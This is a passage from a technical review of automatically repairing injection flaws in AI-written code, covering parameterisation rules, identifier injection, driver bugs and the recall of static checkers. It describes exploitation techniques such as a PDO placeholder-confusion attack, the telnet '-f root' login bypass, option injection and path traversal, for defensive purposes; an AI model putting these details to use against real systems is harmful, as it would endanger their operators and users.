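Some later tools still used only sanitisers because these are easy to insert. In *Towards Web Application Security by Automated Code Correction* (2020), Morgado, Medeiros and Neves describe a PHP tool that adds lines but never modifies existing ones, which lowers the risk of producing a program that won't run. For SQL injection, the tool adds an escaping function. Morgado and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves values outside quotes exposed.

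### Codemodder's rules for Python and Java

Rewriting rules of this kind are available as open-source software. Codemodder, a framework from Pixee, runs small programs called codemods that each replace one insecure pattern with a secure one. According to Pixee's *Codemodder Framework*, a codemod may not call a network service or use randomness, and it must have test cases showing code before and after the change. Codemods have no learned parts, so they would fit into a wrapper.

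The Python rule makes almost exactly the change that the shop handler needs. The example in Pixee's *Parameterize SQL Queries* uses SQLite. In the customer search, the same change would look like this:

```diff
- cur.execute("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
+ cur.execute("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The rule doesn't need a scanner report and, according to its documentation, can't confirm that the code is exploitable. Because it is a tree rule, it also binds some values that were never dangerous, which normally does no harm.

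The correct placeholder form depends on the database library, but Python programs often don't declare the types of their variables, so it may be impossible to tell from the code which module `cur` belongs to. Pixee's *Python Vulnerability Remediation*, a marketing article, lists four supported libraries, including SQLite's and one for PostgreSQL, and describes the rule as using each library's own form. That can only work where the rule can identify the library. A query with the wrong form fails the first time it runs, so an ordinary test will reveal the mistake. Pixee recommends that a developer give each change a cursory review before merging it.

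A wrapper can identify the correct placeholder form more reliably than a general tool can. It can require the generator to use one database module throughout the project, or read the module's name from the project's settings, and the module determines the form.

The Java rule carries the stricter label "Merge After Review". A Java version of the customer search, rewritten on the pattern of Pixee's *Refactored to use parameterized SQL APIs*, shows how much more has to change:

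```diff
- Statement stmt = conn.createStatement();
- ResultSet rows = stmt.executeQuery("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'");
+ PreparedStatement stmt = conn.prepareStatement("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = ?");
+ stmt.setString(1, name);
+ ResultSet rows = stmt.executeQuery();
```

Pixee expects no functional differences but wants a person to verify the change because it is complex. In Java, a `Statement` can run any number of queries, and programs often create one before they have the text of any query. A program must supply a query's text when it creates a `PreparedStatement`, which can run only that query. The rule therefore has to change the variable's type and move the query to an earlier call. If a later line used `stmt` for a second query, that line would have to change too.

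According to the programmers' documentation, Codemodder's Java rule, *Class SQLParameterizer*, looks for calls that execute a query through a `Statement`, and skips those whose argument is a plain string literal, since these contain no input. If the argument is a variable, the rule tries to trace it to the expression that defined it, but only if there is exactly one. In the city search, `where` gets its value in two places, so the trace would stop at the variable and the rule would presumably leave the query unchanged, although the algorithms from 2009 and 2010 can both handle it. Pixee says that its fixed rules cannot handle custom frameworks, sanitising that depends on context, or data flows that span several files. Its commercial product passes those cases to a language model.

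Another class, Codemodder's *Class SQLInjectionFixComposer*, parameterises inputs that supply data and adds a validation step for inputs that change the query's structure, such as table and column names. Another rule covers Hibernate, a Java library with its own query language. The example in Pixee's *Refactored to use parameterized HQL APIs* shows why the rewritten code should be reviewed. It writes the placeholder as `:parameter0` and then passes `":parameter0"` to `setParameter`. Hibernate expects the name without the colon, so a program with this line would stop with an error.

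### How well fixed rules do in practice

Recent evaluations of such rules are less detailed than the academic ones from 2009 and 2010. Latio's *The Actually Useful Product Guide* (2025), an analyst's comparison of security products, tested tools that generate fixes for reported flaws. Tools with fixed rules usually produced good fixes but covered few of the findings. Tools that sent only the code and the finding to a language model attempted far more, but their accuracy was very uneven. Multi-step systems built around AI agents produced good fixes and covered many findings. Pixee reports that developers merged 76% of its fixes after reviewing them, but this figure combines rule-based and AI-written fixes and covers every type of flaw. Developers may also reject a correct fix or merge a wrong one. *Securing AI Code Generation Through Automated Pattern-Based Patching* (Altiero, Cotroneo and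 colleagues, 2025) applied pattern-based patches specifically to AI-written code.

In the formula for the remaining flaws, the rewriter's success rate *f* can be split along the lines of Latio's distinction. It is the share of reported flaws for which the rewriter has a rule, multiplied by the share of its attempts that are correct. A hypothetical tool that attempts half of the flaws and gets 98% of those right has *f* = 0.49. Improving its existing rules would barely raise that figure, so it needs rules for more ways of building a query. The algorithm by Thomas et al. and TAPS both show that such rules can cover most of them. Codemodder's developers seem to have chosen to cover fewer, perhaps because a developer who has to approve a change will accept three altered lines more readily than altered argument lists across six functions. There is less reason to keep changes short in a wrapper,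 where often no person reads them.

### When a rewrite is safe and faithful

A rewrite is safe if no untrusted character can enter the template on any path to the database call, and the database does not paste the value into a new query after receiving it. The wrapper's second taint check covers the first condition, and a tree rule can catch quoted placeholders. A stored procedure, which is a program kept inside the database, can violate the second condition, moving the injection flaw to a place the wrapper may never check.

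Faithfulness takes longer to define. Let *Q*(*x*) be the query text that the old program builds from the inputs *x*, and let *T* and *v*(*x*) be the template and the values that the new program sends for the same request. The rewrite is faithful if

running *T* with *v*(*x*) has the same effect as running *Q*(*x*)

for every *x* that stays inside its literals in *Q*(*x*). For other inputs the two should differ, since that is the purpose of the repair. The difference isn't limited to attacks. A customer called O'Brien gets a syntax error from the old handler, because the apostrophe in the name closes the literal, and gets a list of orders from the new one.

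This definition imposes several conditions. Each placeholder must replace one complete value, including its quotes, and any constant part of the value must move into the argument. On every path, the program must supply as many values as there are placeholders, in the right order. Any code that inspects the query text must still work with the new text. The twin-string algorithm could relax this last condition by keeping the old strings for code that inspects them, as long as the program no longer executes the old strings.

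Other conditions are easier to overlook because the rewritten line looks correct:

| Situation in the old program | Effect of the old query | Effect of a careless rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| The program doubles the apostrophes in `name` first | searches for `O'Brien` | searches for `O''Brien` |
| `name` gets a new value after the concatenation but before `execute` | uses the old value | uses the new value |
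| The query also contains a fixed `LIKE 'A%'`, and the module's placeholder is `%s` | runs normally | fails, because the module reads `%'` as a faulty placeholder |
| In SQLite, the text `42` follows `total * 2 =` without quotes | compares two numbers | compares a number with a string and finds nothing |
| `name` is Python's null value, `None` | never runs, because Python can't join `None` to a string | runs and finds nothing |

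The doubled apostrophes matter most in code that the programmer had already tried to make safe. The database removes escaping when it parses a literal, but it doesn't parse a bound value as SQL, so the extra apostrophe stays in the data. The worked example in the TAPS patent keeps the program's filter function, `f`, around the bound input. This is right if `f` rejects bad input or changes its spelling for a reason unrelated to SQL, but wrong if `f` escapes apostrophes. A rewriter therefore needs a list of escaping functions to remove. It could start with the list of sanitisers that the taint analysis already uses, though removing a function is riskier than recognising it if other code uses the same escaped value.

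TAPS and the twin-string algorithm avoid binding the changed `name` by saving the value at the point of concatenation. A rule that moves the variable into the `execute` call, as Codemodder's Python rule does, must make sure that nothing assigns to the variable between the concatenation and the call. For numbers, the rewriter can consult the database schema, as ASSIST does, and convert the input before binding it. But in Python, `int("abc")` raises an error inside the handler, whereas the old program would have received a database error, which it may have had code to handle.

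A wrapper can test many of these conditions by running the old and new versions with the same harmless inputs on copies of a test database and comparing the results. The inputs should include an empty string, a missing value and a percent sign. Agreement on a few dozen inputs is evidence that the rewrite is faithful, but it isn't proof. Tools that prove two SQL queries equivalent could go further. *SeQLean* (2026) does this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and treats injection as a failure of equivalence. It shows that an attack has changed the intended query by giving a database on which the two queries return different answers. To check a rewrite, such a tool would compare the old query containing a harmless value with the template bound to the same value. The proof would hold for any table contents, but only for that pair of queries, and it would not cover the surrounding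 Python code.

*SeQLean* leaves out programs in which the user supplies the whole query, because there is no intended query to compare it with. The rewriters don't handle these programs either. TAPS, for example, did not transform the queries typed into Warp CMS.

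## Which injection flaws can parameterisation not remove?

The shop handler still concatenates `sort`. A rewriter that treated this field like `name` would produce the following code:

```python
sql = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = ? ORDER BY ?"
cur.execute(sql, (name, sort))
```

No text from the request enters the query, so the wrapper's second taint check passes and the program runs, but it no longer sorts the orders. A placeholder stands for a value, so the database treats a bound `placed_on` as a string rather than a column name, and every row has the same sort key.

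PostgreSQL accepts a placeholder as the sort key in an ORDER BY clause but does not sort by it. Lewis (2017) reported this as a bug in *ORDER BY $1 behaves inconsistently*, and Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, replied that sorting by a constant is useless, so the database discards the clause. A quoted string in the same position raises an error. SQLite also accepts a placeholder there and leaves the rows unsorted whatever the program binds, as klaus (2022) pointed out in *Placeholder as ORDER BY expression*. For MySQL, Steel (2007) reported in *Parameter in order by clause doesn't order* that version 5.0.27 sorted by the bound column but version 5.0.46 did not. MySQL's developers closed the report as "Not a Bug". Steel's query also had a limit of ten rows, so without the sort it could return the wrong ten.

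Ordinary tests can miss this mistake. If the test database happens to store orders by date, a test that sorts by `placed_on` still gets the expected result. A placeholder for a table name at least fails visibly, because the database can't parse the query.

### What a correct repair needs

A correct repair lets the user choose among names that the program already contains:

```python
columns = {"date": "placed_on", "price": "price"}
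sort = columns.get(request.args["sort"], "placed_on")
```

The PHP manual's page *SQL Injection* tells programmers to check every dynamic part of a query, except data, against a list of allowed values. OWASP recommends mapping the input to legal names, and considers user-chosen table and column names a sign of poor design. An automatic rewriter would have difficulty applying either fix because the original handler contains no list of allowed values.

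The rewriter could take the names from the database schema. A participant in the PostgreSQL mailing-list thread *ORDER BY in prepared statements* proposed a "protected statement" that would check names against the database's catalogue. This would stop the injection but allow every column in the table. If `orders` had a `profit` column that the page never displays, anyone could sort by it and learn which orders earned the most.

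Quoting the name as an identifier keeps the input inside a single name, and the rewriter doesn't need the schema. But it has the same drawback of breaking a working input such as `price DESC`.

Sort direction is easier to repair because SQL has only two keywords for it, `ASC` and `DESC`. OWASP suggests converting the input to a Boolean and letting the program pick the keyword. A rewriter can do this without human input, though it has to handle upper and lower case. The example in PHP's manual compares the input with `DESC`, so a user who sends `desc` gets an ascending sort.

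Some inputs in an `ORDER BY` clause are values. Chauchefoin's *Why ORMs and Prepared Statements Can't (Always) Win* describes an injection flaw in Soko, the package search site of Gentoo Linux. Soko sorted results by their similarity to the search term, which the query contained as a string literal, so a placeholder worked there. Elsewhere in the search, the fix had to change a function that returned SQL text, because plain text can't carry bound values. The new function adds its conditions directly to a query object. As printed in the article, it also skips every search term it successfully encodes as JSON, apparently because of an inverted test. That version would be safe from injection but would ignore nearly everything the user typed.

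### How common identifier injection is

Momeni, Laverghetta and colleagues surveyed ten database libraries for Java, PHP, C# and JavaScript in *Measuring the Absolute and Relative Prevalence of SQL Concatenations and SQL-Identifier Injections*, the extended version of the GitHub study by Dennis and colleagues. None of the libraries could bind an identifier, such as a table or column name. The GitHub crawl yielded 2,883,293 distinct files containing SQL, and a classifier built from regular expressions found concatenated identifiers in 9.5% of them. Among files that concatenated anything into a query, the share with concatenated identifiers was 27% for Java, 22% for C# and 6% for PHP. The classifier was right for 93.4% of the 1,155 files checked by hand.

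A concatenated identifier is exploitable only if an attacker can control it and the code runs. Momeni and colleagues therefore inspected 152 applications from the hand-checked sample, 88 of them web applications. They installed those that looked vulnerable and tried to inject SQL, usually a command that makes the database sleep. They succeeded through an identifier in 20 of the 88 web applications (22.7%): 15 of 40 in PHP, 4 of 21 in Java and 1 of 27 in C#.

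This figure covers only applications that join an identifier into an SQL query, although the abstracts of both versions give it as a share of "web applications". The journal version applies it to an estimated 262,000 files that do this, and arrives at 62,000 exploitable ones. With a sample of 88, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 33%. The true rate may also be higher because the researchers tested only one file per project and counted an application as not exploitable if they couldn't install and attack it within two hours.

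Twelve of the 20 successful attacks went through an `ORDER BY` clause. Sort columns were exploitable in more than half of the applications that concatenated them, but table names were exploitable in only about a tenth, probably because developers usually set the table names themselves and let visitors choose how to sort. The attack tool sqlmap missed three of the flaws the researchers exploited. In one, the user's input was used as a table name, so an injected subquery needed an alias to be valid SQL. An AI-written application may therefore still have this type of flaw even if sqlmap finds nothing.

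The study also covers published vulnerability reports. In their introduction, Dennis and colleagues say that 153 of 1,775 SQL injection reports from 2022 (8.6%) concerned identifiers. But their results section applies the same percentage to the 1,505 reports with enough detail to classify, which gives about 130. The journal version confirms 130 and adds 170 from 2023, or 12.7% of that year's classifiable reports. Momeni and colleagues conclude that the problem appears to be growing, but the evidence for a trend is weak because the share of reports they couldn't classify also rose, from 15% to about 33%.

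According to Dennis and colleagues, prepared statements would have prevented all the other SQL injections they analysed, so a perfect parameteriser could have removed about 91% of the classifiable flaws from 2022. Most of these flaws were in human-written code, and the share would be lower for a generator that already binds most of its values.

### Queries that users are meant to write

Some programs, like phpMyAdmin, deliberately let users write SQL. If a shop lets its accountants type a condition such as `price > 100 AND city = 'Paris'`, there is no single value to bind. A rewriter that bound the whole condition would turn it into a string, and it would no longer work as a filter.

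The programmer could replace the free text with a form that offers a column, an operator and a value. The program would take the column and the operator from lists and bind the value. But users would lose some freedom, and the code doesn't show whether they need it.

If they do, the protection has to come from the database. OWASP recommends accounts with minimal privileges, and views that expose only part of a table. An accountant's query could run under an account that can read one view and change nothing. A wrapper needs access to the database's permissions to check that the program uses such an account, and someone still has to decide what accountants may see.

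### Drivers that only imitate parameterised queries

The safety of binding depends on the driver, the library that connects the program to the database. Some drivers insert the values into the query text and send the database one finished string. PHP's database interface, PDO, does this by default for MySQL. In an example from PT SWARM's *Hack the Elephant One Bite at a Time*, a program prepares a query ending in `id = ?` and binds the number 1, but the server's log contains only an ordinary query ending in `id = '1'`. With this behaviour turned off, the query and the value arrive in separate steps.

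To emulate binding, PDO has to find the placeholders in the query and ignore question marks inside strings, names and comments. hashkitten (2025), in *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements*, found a way to mislead it in code like this:

```php
$stmt = $pdo->prepare("SELECT $col FROM fruit WHERE name = ?");
```

Before this line, the program puts `$col` between backticks, MySQL's quotation marks for names, and doubles any backtick in the input, which normally keeps the input inside the name. The attacker sends a column name that contains a question mark and a null byte (character code zero). PDO's parser can't match a quoted name that contains a null byte, so it treats the question mark as a placeholder. It then inserts the value of `name` there, escaped for a string but not for a column name. A backtick in that value closes the column name, and MySQL runs what follows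 as SQL. In PHP 8.3 and earlier, the attack works without the null byte.

If hashkitten's program escapes `name` by hand instead of binding it, the program is no longer exploitable. A rewriter that binds the values but leaves an escaped column name in the query could therefore create a flaw in a program that had none. Turning emulation off prevents this, and a wrapper can enforce that setting automatically.

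Other drivers have had similar flaws. Sonar found six PostgreSQL client libraries that could mishandle negative numbers when they inserted values into queries themselves. If a query subtracts a parameter and the user supplies −1, the two minus signs can form the comment marker `--`. One of them, the JavaScript library pg-promise, has a 2025 CVE number. In 2026 the Go driver pgx needed a fix for placeholders inside a special kind of quoted string. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41889* (2026) lists four conditions for that attack, including a non-default mode, and describes it as unlikely outside contrived cases.

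The Python MySQL driver asyncmy escapes the values of a dictionary but not its keys, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-65896*, so an attacker who controls the keys can inject SQL. This could happen if a program accepts JSON and binds a field without checking that it is a string.

Taint analysis of the application can't reveal any of these flaws, because the program binds its values correctly. The wrapper needs a list of safe driver versions and settings. Its acceptance message for `orders.py` should also include the condition that the driver keeps values separate from the query.

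### Shell commands

The standard repair replaces the command string with a list of arguments, as in this shortened version of an example from Pyre's *Commandline arguments injection*:

```diff
- subprocess.run("/usr/bin/spellcheck -l " + text, shell=True)
+ subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/spellcheck", "-l", text])
```

No shell parses `text` any more, so a user can't use `&&` to add a second command.

A rewriter can make this change mechanically if the command is one program with simple arguments, but it has to split the constant text exactly as the shell would. Pipes, wildcards and redirection to a file are features of the shell, so a command that uses them needs a longer rewrite. The old command also splits an input with spaces, such as two file names, into separate arguments, while the new one passes it as a single argument. The code may not show whether the programmer meant to let users enter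 more than one file name.

Some existing rules make a simpler change that doesn't work. A rule from Semgrep replaces `shell=True` with `shell=False` and leaves the rest of the line unchanged. Pixee's *Use `shell=False` in `subprocess` Function Calls* does the same, and its example keeps the command as the string `"echo 'hi'"`. On Linux and macOS, Python then looks for a program whose name is that entire string, and the call fails. The result is safe but the feature is broken, and any test that runs the line will reveal the error.

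Passing arguments as a correct list still allows an attacker to inject options, because most command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. Sonar's *Argument Injection Explained* stresses that this works without a shell, so quoting the value for a shell doesn't prevent it. Many programs accept `--` as a marker that everything after it is plain data, but some older ones don't, so a rewriter needs to know how each program handles its arguments before inserting the marker. It could instead reject values that start with a hyphen, but this would also reject negative numbers.

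Attackers exploited a flaw of this type in 2026. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-24061* (2026), a remote user could bypass the login of GNU's telnet server by setting the user name to `-f root`. The security company Rapid7 explains that the server started the login program without a shell. The `-f` option tells that program to skip authentication.

An interface that accepts a list of arguments can still pass them through a shell. According to an August 2026 entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, the Java library PowSyBl took lists of arguments but joined them into one string and passed that to a shell. A database driver that emulates binding does much the same with a query. A wrapper that treated list arguments as safe would have accepted the program.

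### Web pages

In a web page, as in SQL, the right escaping depends on where the value appears. Suppose the shop builds a page from these pieces:

```python
"<p>Orders for " + name + "</p>"
"<a href='" + site + "'>Website</a>"
"<script>var customer = '" + name + "';</script>"
```

Python's `html.escape` is enough for the first line because it replaces characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as text. It doesn't protect the second line, because an address that begins with `javascript:` runs as code when somebody clicks the link, even if it contains no characters that `html.escape` changes. The program has to check the start of the address, for example by allowing only `http:` and `https:`.

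In the third line, HTML escaping is wrong because browsers don't decode HTML escapes inside a script, so the name O'Brien would become `O&#x27;Brien`. The rewriter has to encode the value as a JavaScript string and also escape `<`, because a `</script>` in the value would otherwise end the script early.

A rewriter can find the value's position by parsing the constant HTML around it, much as TAPS parses a symbolic query. This is harder when the opening tag and the value come from templates in different files. The rewriter must also check whether the program has already escaped the value, because escaping it twice would make the escape codes visible to the reader.

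No parser can determine whether a value is supposed to contain HTML. If staff write product descriptions with bold text and links, escaping the descriptions makes the page show the tags instead of the formatting. Such a field needs a filter that keeps harmless tags and removes the rest, and somebody has to choose which tags to keep.

### Log entries and file paths

A call to Python's logging module can look parameterised without being safe:

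```python
log.info("search for %s", name)
```

The comma separates the message from the value, as in a database call, but the logging module inserts the value into the text, so an attacker can still forge a log entry by putting a line break in `name`. A rewriter can replace line breaks in logged values with the visible characters `\n`, or write each entry as a JSON object. This is best done once, in the application's log settings, without changing error traces, which legitimately span several lines.

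The rewriter has to account for the log's format. If entries consist of fields such as `user=Acme refund=no`, a user can add a false field without a line break. A program that displays the log as a web page also needs its own HTML escaping.

File paths have a structure too, since `..` means the parent directory. If a handler opens `"invoices/" + filename`, a user can send `../settings.py`. A rewriter can resolve the path and check that it is still inside the intended directory:

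```python
base = Path("invoices").resolve()
path = (base / filename).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(base):
    raise ValueError("path outside invoices")
```

Comparing the two paths as plain strings would be a mistake, because `invoices-old` also begins with `invoices`. The repair works if the constant `invoices/` marks the intended boundary. But the programmer may have meant to restrict users to their own company's subdirectory, and a handler that calls `open(filename)` specifies no boundary. The check also doesn't stop one customer from opening another's invoice in the same directory. If other users can change files there, they may replace a file with a link to another location after the check but before the handler opens it.

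### Where the programmer's intention comes in

Each repair has to keep legitimate inputs working. For a value inside a string literal, the query language determines which inputs are legitimate. A literal can hold any string, and a parameterised query can carry all of them. For a column name or a path, the interpreter accepts more inputs than the programmer meant to allow, and the code often doesn't record which ones were intended.

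| Where the input goes | Mechanical rewrite | What the rewriter must know | What only a person can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL value | placeholder | the driver, its version and settings | usually nothing |
| Sort direction | choice between two constants | how the program spells them | usually nothing |
| Column or table name | check against the schema | the schema | which names users may choose |
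| Whole query or condition | none | the account's permissions | what users may read or change |
| Shell argument | argument list, with `--` if supported | the called program's options | whether users may pass several arguments or options |
| Text in a web page | escaping for the position | the surrounding HTML and any earlier escaping | whether the value may contain formatting |
| Link address | check of the start of the address | the usual safe schemes | whether other schemes or sites are allowed |
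| Log entry | escaped line breaks or JSON | the log format and its readers | usually nothing |
| File path | check against a base directory | the directory | which files each user may open |

The facts in the third column are available outside the handler, in the project's settings, the database or the documentation of the called program. A wrapper can collect them once per project and apply the rewrites automatically. For the decisions in the last column, it has to stop and display a specific question, such as which columns customers may sort by.

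The generator may be able to identify which columns to allow, because the original request may have named them. The wrapper can then check that the program chooses only from a fixed list and that every name on it exists in the schema, but it can't check whether `profit` should be on the list.

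## What do static checkers catch and miss in AI-written code?

CodeQL missed most of the known vulnerabilities that its queries should have found in human-written projects. The share it misses may differ for AI-written code, and researchers have compared checkers' results on such code with human labels, security tests and live attacks.

### Totals that match and verdicts that don't

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) examined 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written, criticised and revised, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task targets one weakness from the CWE Top 25, MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, and a reviewer labelled each program for that weakness only. A second reviewer independently labelled one program per task and nearly always agreed.

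By these labels, 61% of the programs were secure. Semgrep rated 60% secure and CodeQL 80%. Although Semgrep's total was nearly right, its verdicts matched the labels for only 65% of the programs. CodeQL's verdicts matched for 61%, the same share that a checker that never reported anything would have matched.

Semgrep's total comes out right because its misses and its false alarms nearly cancel. Its recall was 54% and its precision 52%, which implies roughly these counts:

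| | Semgrep reports a flaw | Semgrep reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs | 227 | 194 | 421 |
| Secure programs | 205 | 454 | 659 |
| Total | 432 | 648 | 1,080 |

Semgrep missed 194 flawed programs and wrongly reported 205 secure ones, so its count of flawed programs is only 11 too high. Its verdicts are still somewhat better than chance, since a tool that flagged 40% of the programs at random would have a recall of 40% and a precision of 39%. The published figures aren't fully consistent, because the same calculation gives CodeQL an agreement of about 68% instead of the published 61%. This may be because both tools also reported weaknesses other than the one the reviewers were looking for.

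CodeQL's recall was 34% and its precision 67%. The two tools overlapped on 30% of the flawed programs, so a wrapper that acted on a report from either one would catch 54 + 34 − 30 = 58% of them. Adding CodeQL to Semgrep therefore raises recall only from 54% to 58%, and both tools miss the remaining 42%.

Neither tool flagged a program that checks a web address against a regular expression before redirecting the user to it. The pattern is meant to allow only `example.com`, but it may accept an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com`, which leads to `evil.com`. The mistake resembles the unanchored pattern in Utopia News Pro. GPT-4o also often presented the code as secure, and found the flaw only after the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects.

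### SQL, command and script injection

The figures from Firouzi and Ghafari pool many weaknesses, of which injection is only one group. Cocenzo and Bento (2026), in *Security by Default?*, concentrated on injection. They gave seven simple web tasks, such as a comment board, to GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected 630 snippets in Python, JavaScript and PHP. Half came from a plain request and half from a process in which the model reviewed and improved its own code. For the 210 Python and JavaScript snippets from plain requests, the two main checkers reported:

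| Type of finding | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 8 | 8 |
| Command injection | 34 | 13 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 | 21 |
| Improper input validation | 0 | 182 |

The tools reported the same number of SQL injections, all in JavaScript from GPT-5.3, but their counts for the other types differed widely. Four fifths of what the study counts as CodeQL's injection findings are improper input validation, a broad category, so the headline total depends heavily on how a tool labels its reports. In the PHP code, which CodeQL can't analyse, Semgrep reported 14 command injections, 16 code injections and no SQL injections. The free edition of SonarQube, which lacks the commercial version's taint analysis, found no injections in the 630 snippets.

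Semgrep and CodeQL gave the same overall verdict, flawed or not, on 69% of the snippets they both analysed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.16, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement. Nobody labelled these snippets by hand, so the study shows how much the tools disagree but can't show which is right.

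The gap for SQL injection was much larger in the study by Morkonda and colleagues, where GPT-4o reported 51 cases in 567 Python snippets and CodeQL reported none. CodeQL did report 23 cases of cross-site scripting and three of command injection. GPT-4o's reports can't replace labels, and some of the 51 may be harmless, because the researchers also criticise snippets that bind their inputs but don't validate them further. *PurpCode* (2025) also compared analysers on generated code. Amazon's CodeGuru reported 11 of 25 critical weakness types and CodeQL reported four, and a manual check found false alarms among CodeQL's most frequent reports.

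Such counts can't give recall for each type of injection. Measuring that would require a large set of generated programs labelled separately for SQL, command and script injection, with enough flawed programs of each type.

### What a snippet leaves out

One function from Morkonda and colleagues shows why a data-flow checker may find so little in isolated code. IBM's watsonx wrote it for a task that involved pinging an address:

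```python
def ping_url(url):
    pong = os.system("ping " + url)
```

The researchers present this as a command injection, but their table lists no CodeQL finding of that type for watsonx. CodeQL probably didn't flag it because `url` is an ordinary parameter, which it doesn't treat as a taint source.

Generated snippets may also lack imports. Of 500 Python snippets that Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori (2024) collected from four AI assistants for *DeVAIC*, 65 (13%) used a library without importing it. The share was 31% for GitHub Copilot. In one example, a function calls `yaml.load`, which can run code hidden in the data it reads, but the snippet never imports `yaml`. Semgrep, Bandit, CodeQL and an older taint analyser called PyT all reported nothing. The tools probably can't connect the name `yaml` to a library they have rules for. Cotroneo and colleagues say instead that most of these tools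 can't build a syntax tree without the import, but that seems wrong, since Python parses such code without difficulty.

A checker can also fail to report a flaw when it has no model of a library the code uses. In C and C++, the code may fail to compile. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), which tested code from ten AI models, names unsupported libraries, syntax errors and platform incompatibilities as common problems.

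A wrapper can run after the code is added to a project, but an assistant that shows a snippet in a chat window has no project to check. DeVAIC was an early attempt to build a detector for snippets without a project.

### DeVAIC, a detector for incomplete code

DeVAIC searches a program's text without parsing it. To write its rules, Cotroneo and colleagues gathered 240 flawed snippets from two public datasets. They replaced variable names and arguments with numbered labels, so that snippets differing only in their names would look alike. They then compared pairs of similar snippets and extracted the longest sequence of text found in both, in the same order but possibly with gaps. They used these shared patterns to write 85 rules based on regular expressions, covering 35 weakness types.

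One rule looks for a call to `request.args.get`, records the variable that receives the result, and searches for that variable as an argument of another function. This tracks taint through a single step by matching plain text, and it works even on incomplete snippets. Unlike the equations for taint analysis, it can't follow a value through several assignments.

Three people labelled the 500 snippets and judged 271 of them flawed. The detectors performed as follows:

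| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeVAIC | 97% | 92% |
| Bandit | 84% | 62% |
| Semgrep | 91% | 58% |
| CodeQL | 85% | 39% |
| PyT | 96% | 9% |

The researchers added the missing imports before running the other tools, so they can't explain DeVAIC's lead. Part of the lead may come from familiar tasks, because most of the prompts came from two benchmark datasets that overlap with the examples used for DeVAIC's rules. One dataset supplied some of those examples, and the other describes in words the Copilot scenarios that supplied the rest. DeVAIC's recall could be much lower on unfamiliar tasks.

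The test also provides little evidence about SQL injection, which is not among the 35 weaknesses DeVAIC covers and appeared only three times in the labelled code. Command injection appeared 17 times and cross-site scripting 29 times, but the study doesn't give recall for each type. DeVAIC's running time also rises steeply with program length, from about 0.14 seconds for a typical snippet to 75 seconds for a text of 6,892 tokens.

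The recall of the established tools is perhaps the more useful result. Semgrep found 58% of the flawed snippets here and 54% in the set labelled by Firouzi and Ghafari, while CodeQL found 39% and 34%. The two teams labelled code from different models, though their tasks came largely from the same datasets. For small Python programs like these, recall of about a half for Semgrep and a third for CodeQL seems a reasonable estimate.

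### Recall against tests and live attacks

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested Bandit and Semgrep on three benchmarks that differ in how often the tools flag code. SecEvalPlus has 140 Python tasks with separate tests for function and security, and the checkers seldom flag its solutions. The study also used 84 Python tasks from BaxBench, which attacks running backends, and 73 tasks from RiskyPy, chosen because checkers do flag their solutions.

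Two of the generators were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the third was the newer and much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The table covers only programs that worked. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark and generator | Working programs | Insecure programs flagged (recall) | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 14B | 102 | 6% | 8% |
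| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 72B | 280 | 5% | 6% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 347 | 4% | 2% |
| BaxBench, Qwen 14B | 12 | 88% | 75% |
| BaxBench, Qwen 72B | 67 | 41% | 31% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 166 | 32% | 36% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 14B | 53 | 80% | 70% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 72B | 181 | 81% | 71% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 211 | 94% | 86% |

A useful checker would flag insecure programs far more often than secure ones. The two rates are close in every row, and for DeepSeek on BaxBench the tools flagged secure applications slightly more often. A wrapper that accepted only the unflagged RiskyPy programs from DeepSeek would have rejected 90 of the 96 insecure ones and 99 of the 115 secure ones.

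Recall ranges from 4% to 94%, mostly because the benchmarks were built differently. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) kept a task only if a small model could write a working solution and Bandit or Semgrep flagged something in a second solution, written by a stronger model, GPT-4o mini. High recall on these tasks is therefore largely a result of how they were selected. On SecEvalPlus, by contrast, many of the weaknesses leave no pattern in the code that a rule could match. Between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, and the checkers flagged almost none of them.

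The recall figures are also generous because a single alert anywhere in an insecure program counts as catching it. The most frequent alert on BaxBench concerns the network address the server listens on. If an attack succeeded through SQL injection and Semgrep flagged only that address, the program would still count as caught.

GPT-5.1, a language model, decided which RiskyPy programs were secure. To check its labels, two engineers labelled 50 of the programs themselves. They agreed with each other on 66% of them, and the model agreed with one engineer on 74% and the other on 72%. Random errors in the labels make any checker look less informative than it is, so the true gap between the last two columns is probably a little wider on RiskyPy. The other two benchmarks use fixed tests and attacks, which can miss flaws but don't depend on a person's or model's judgement.

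These results don't measure whole-program taint analysis. Bandit and Semgrep ran with general rules, many of which flag a risky function whether or not user input can reach it. Lunghi and colleagues left out CodeQL because they needed a tool fast enough to run after every line, and they acknowledge that better data-flow analysis could change the results. Better analysis would probably reduce the false alarms, but it's less clear whether it would raise recall, given how little CodeQL found in the labelled snippets.

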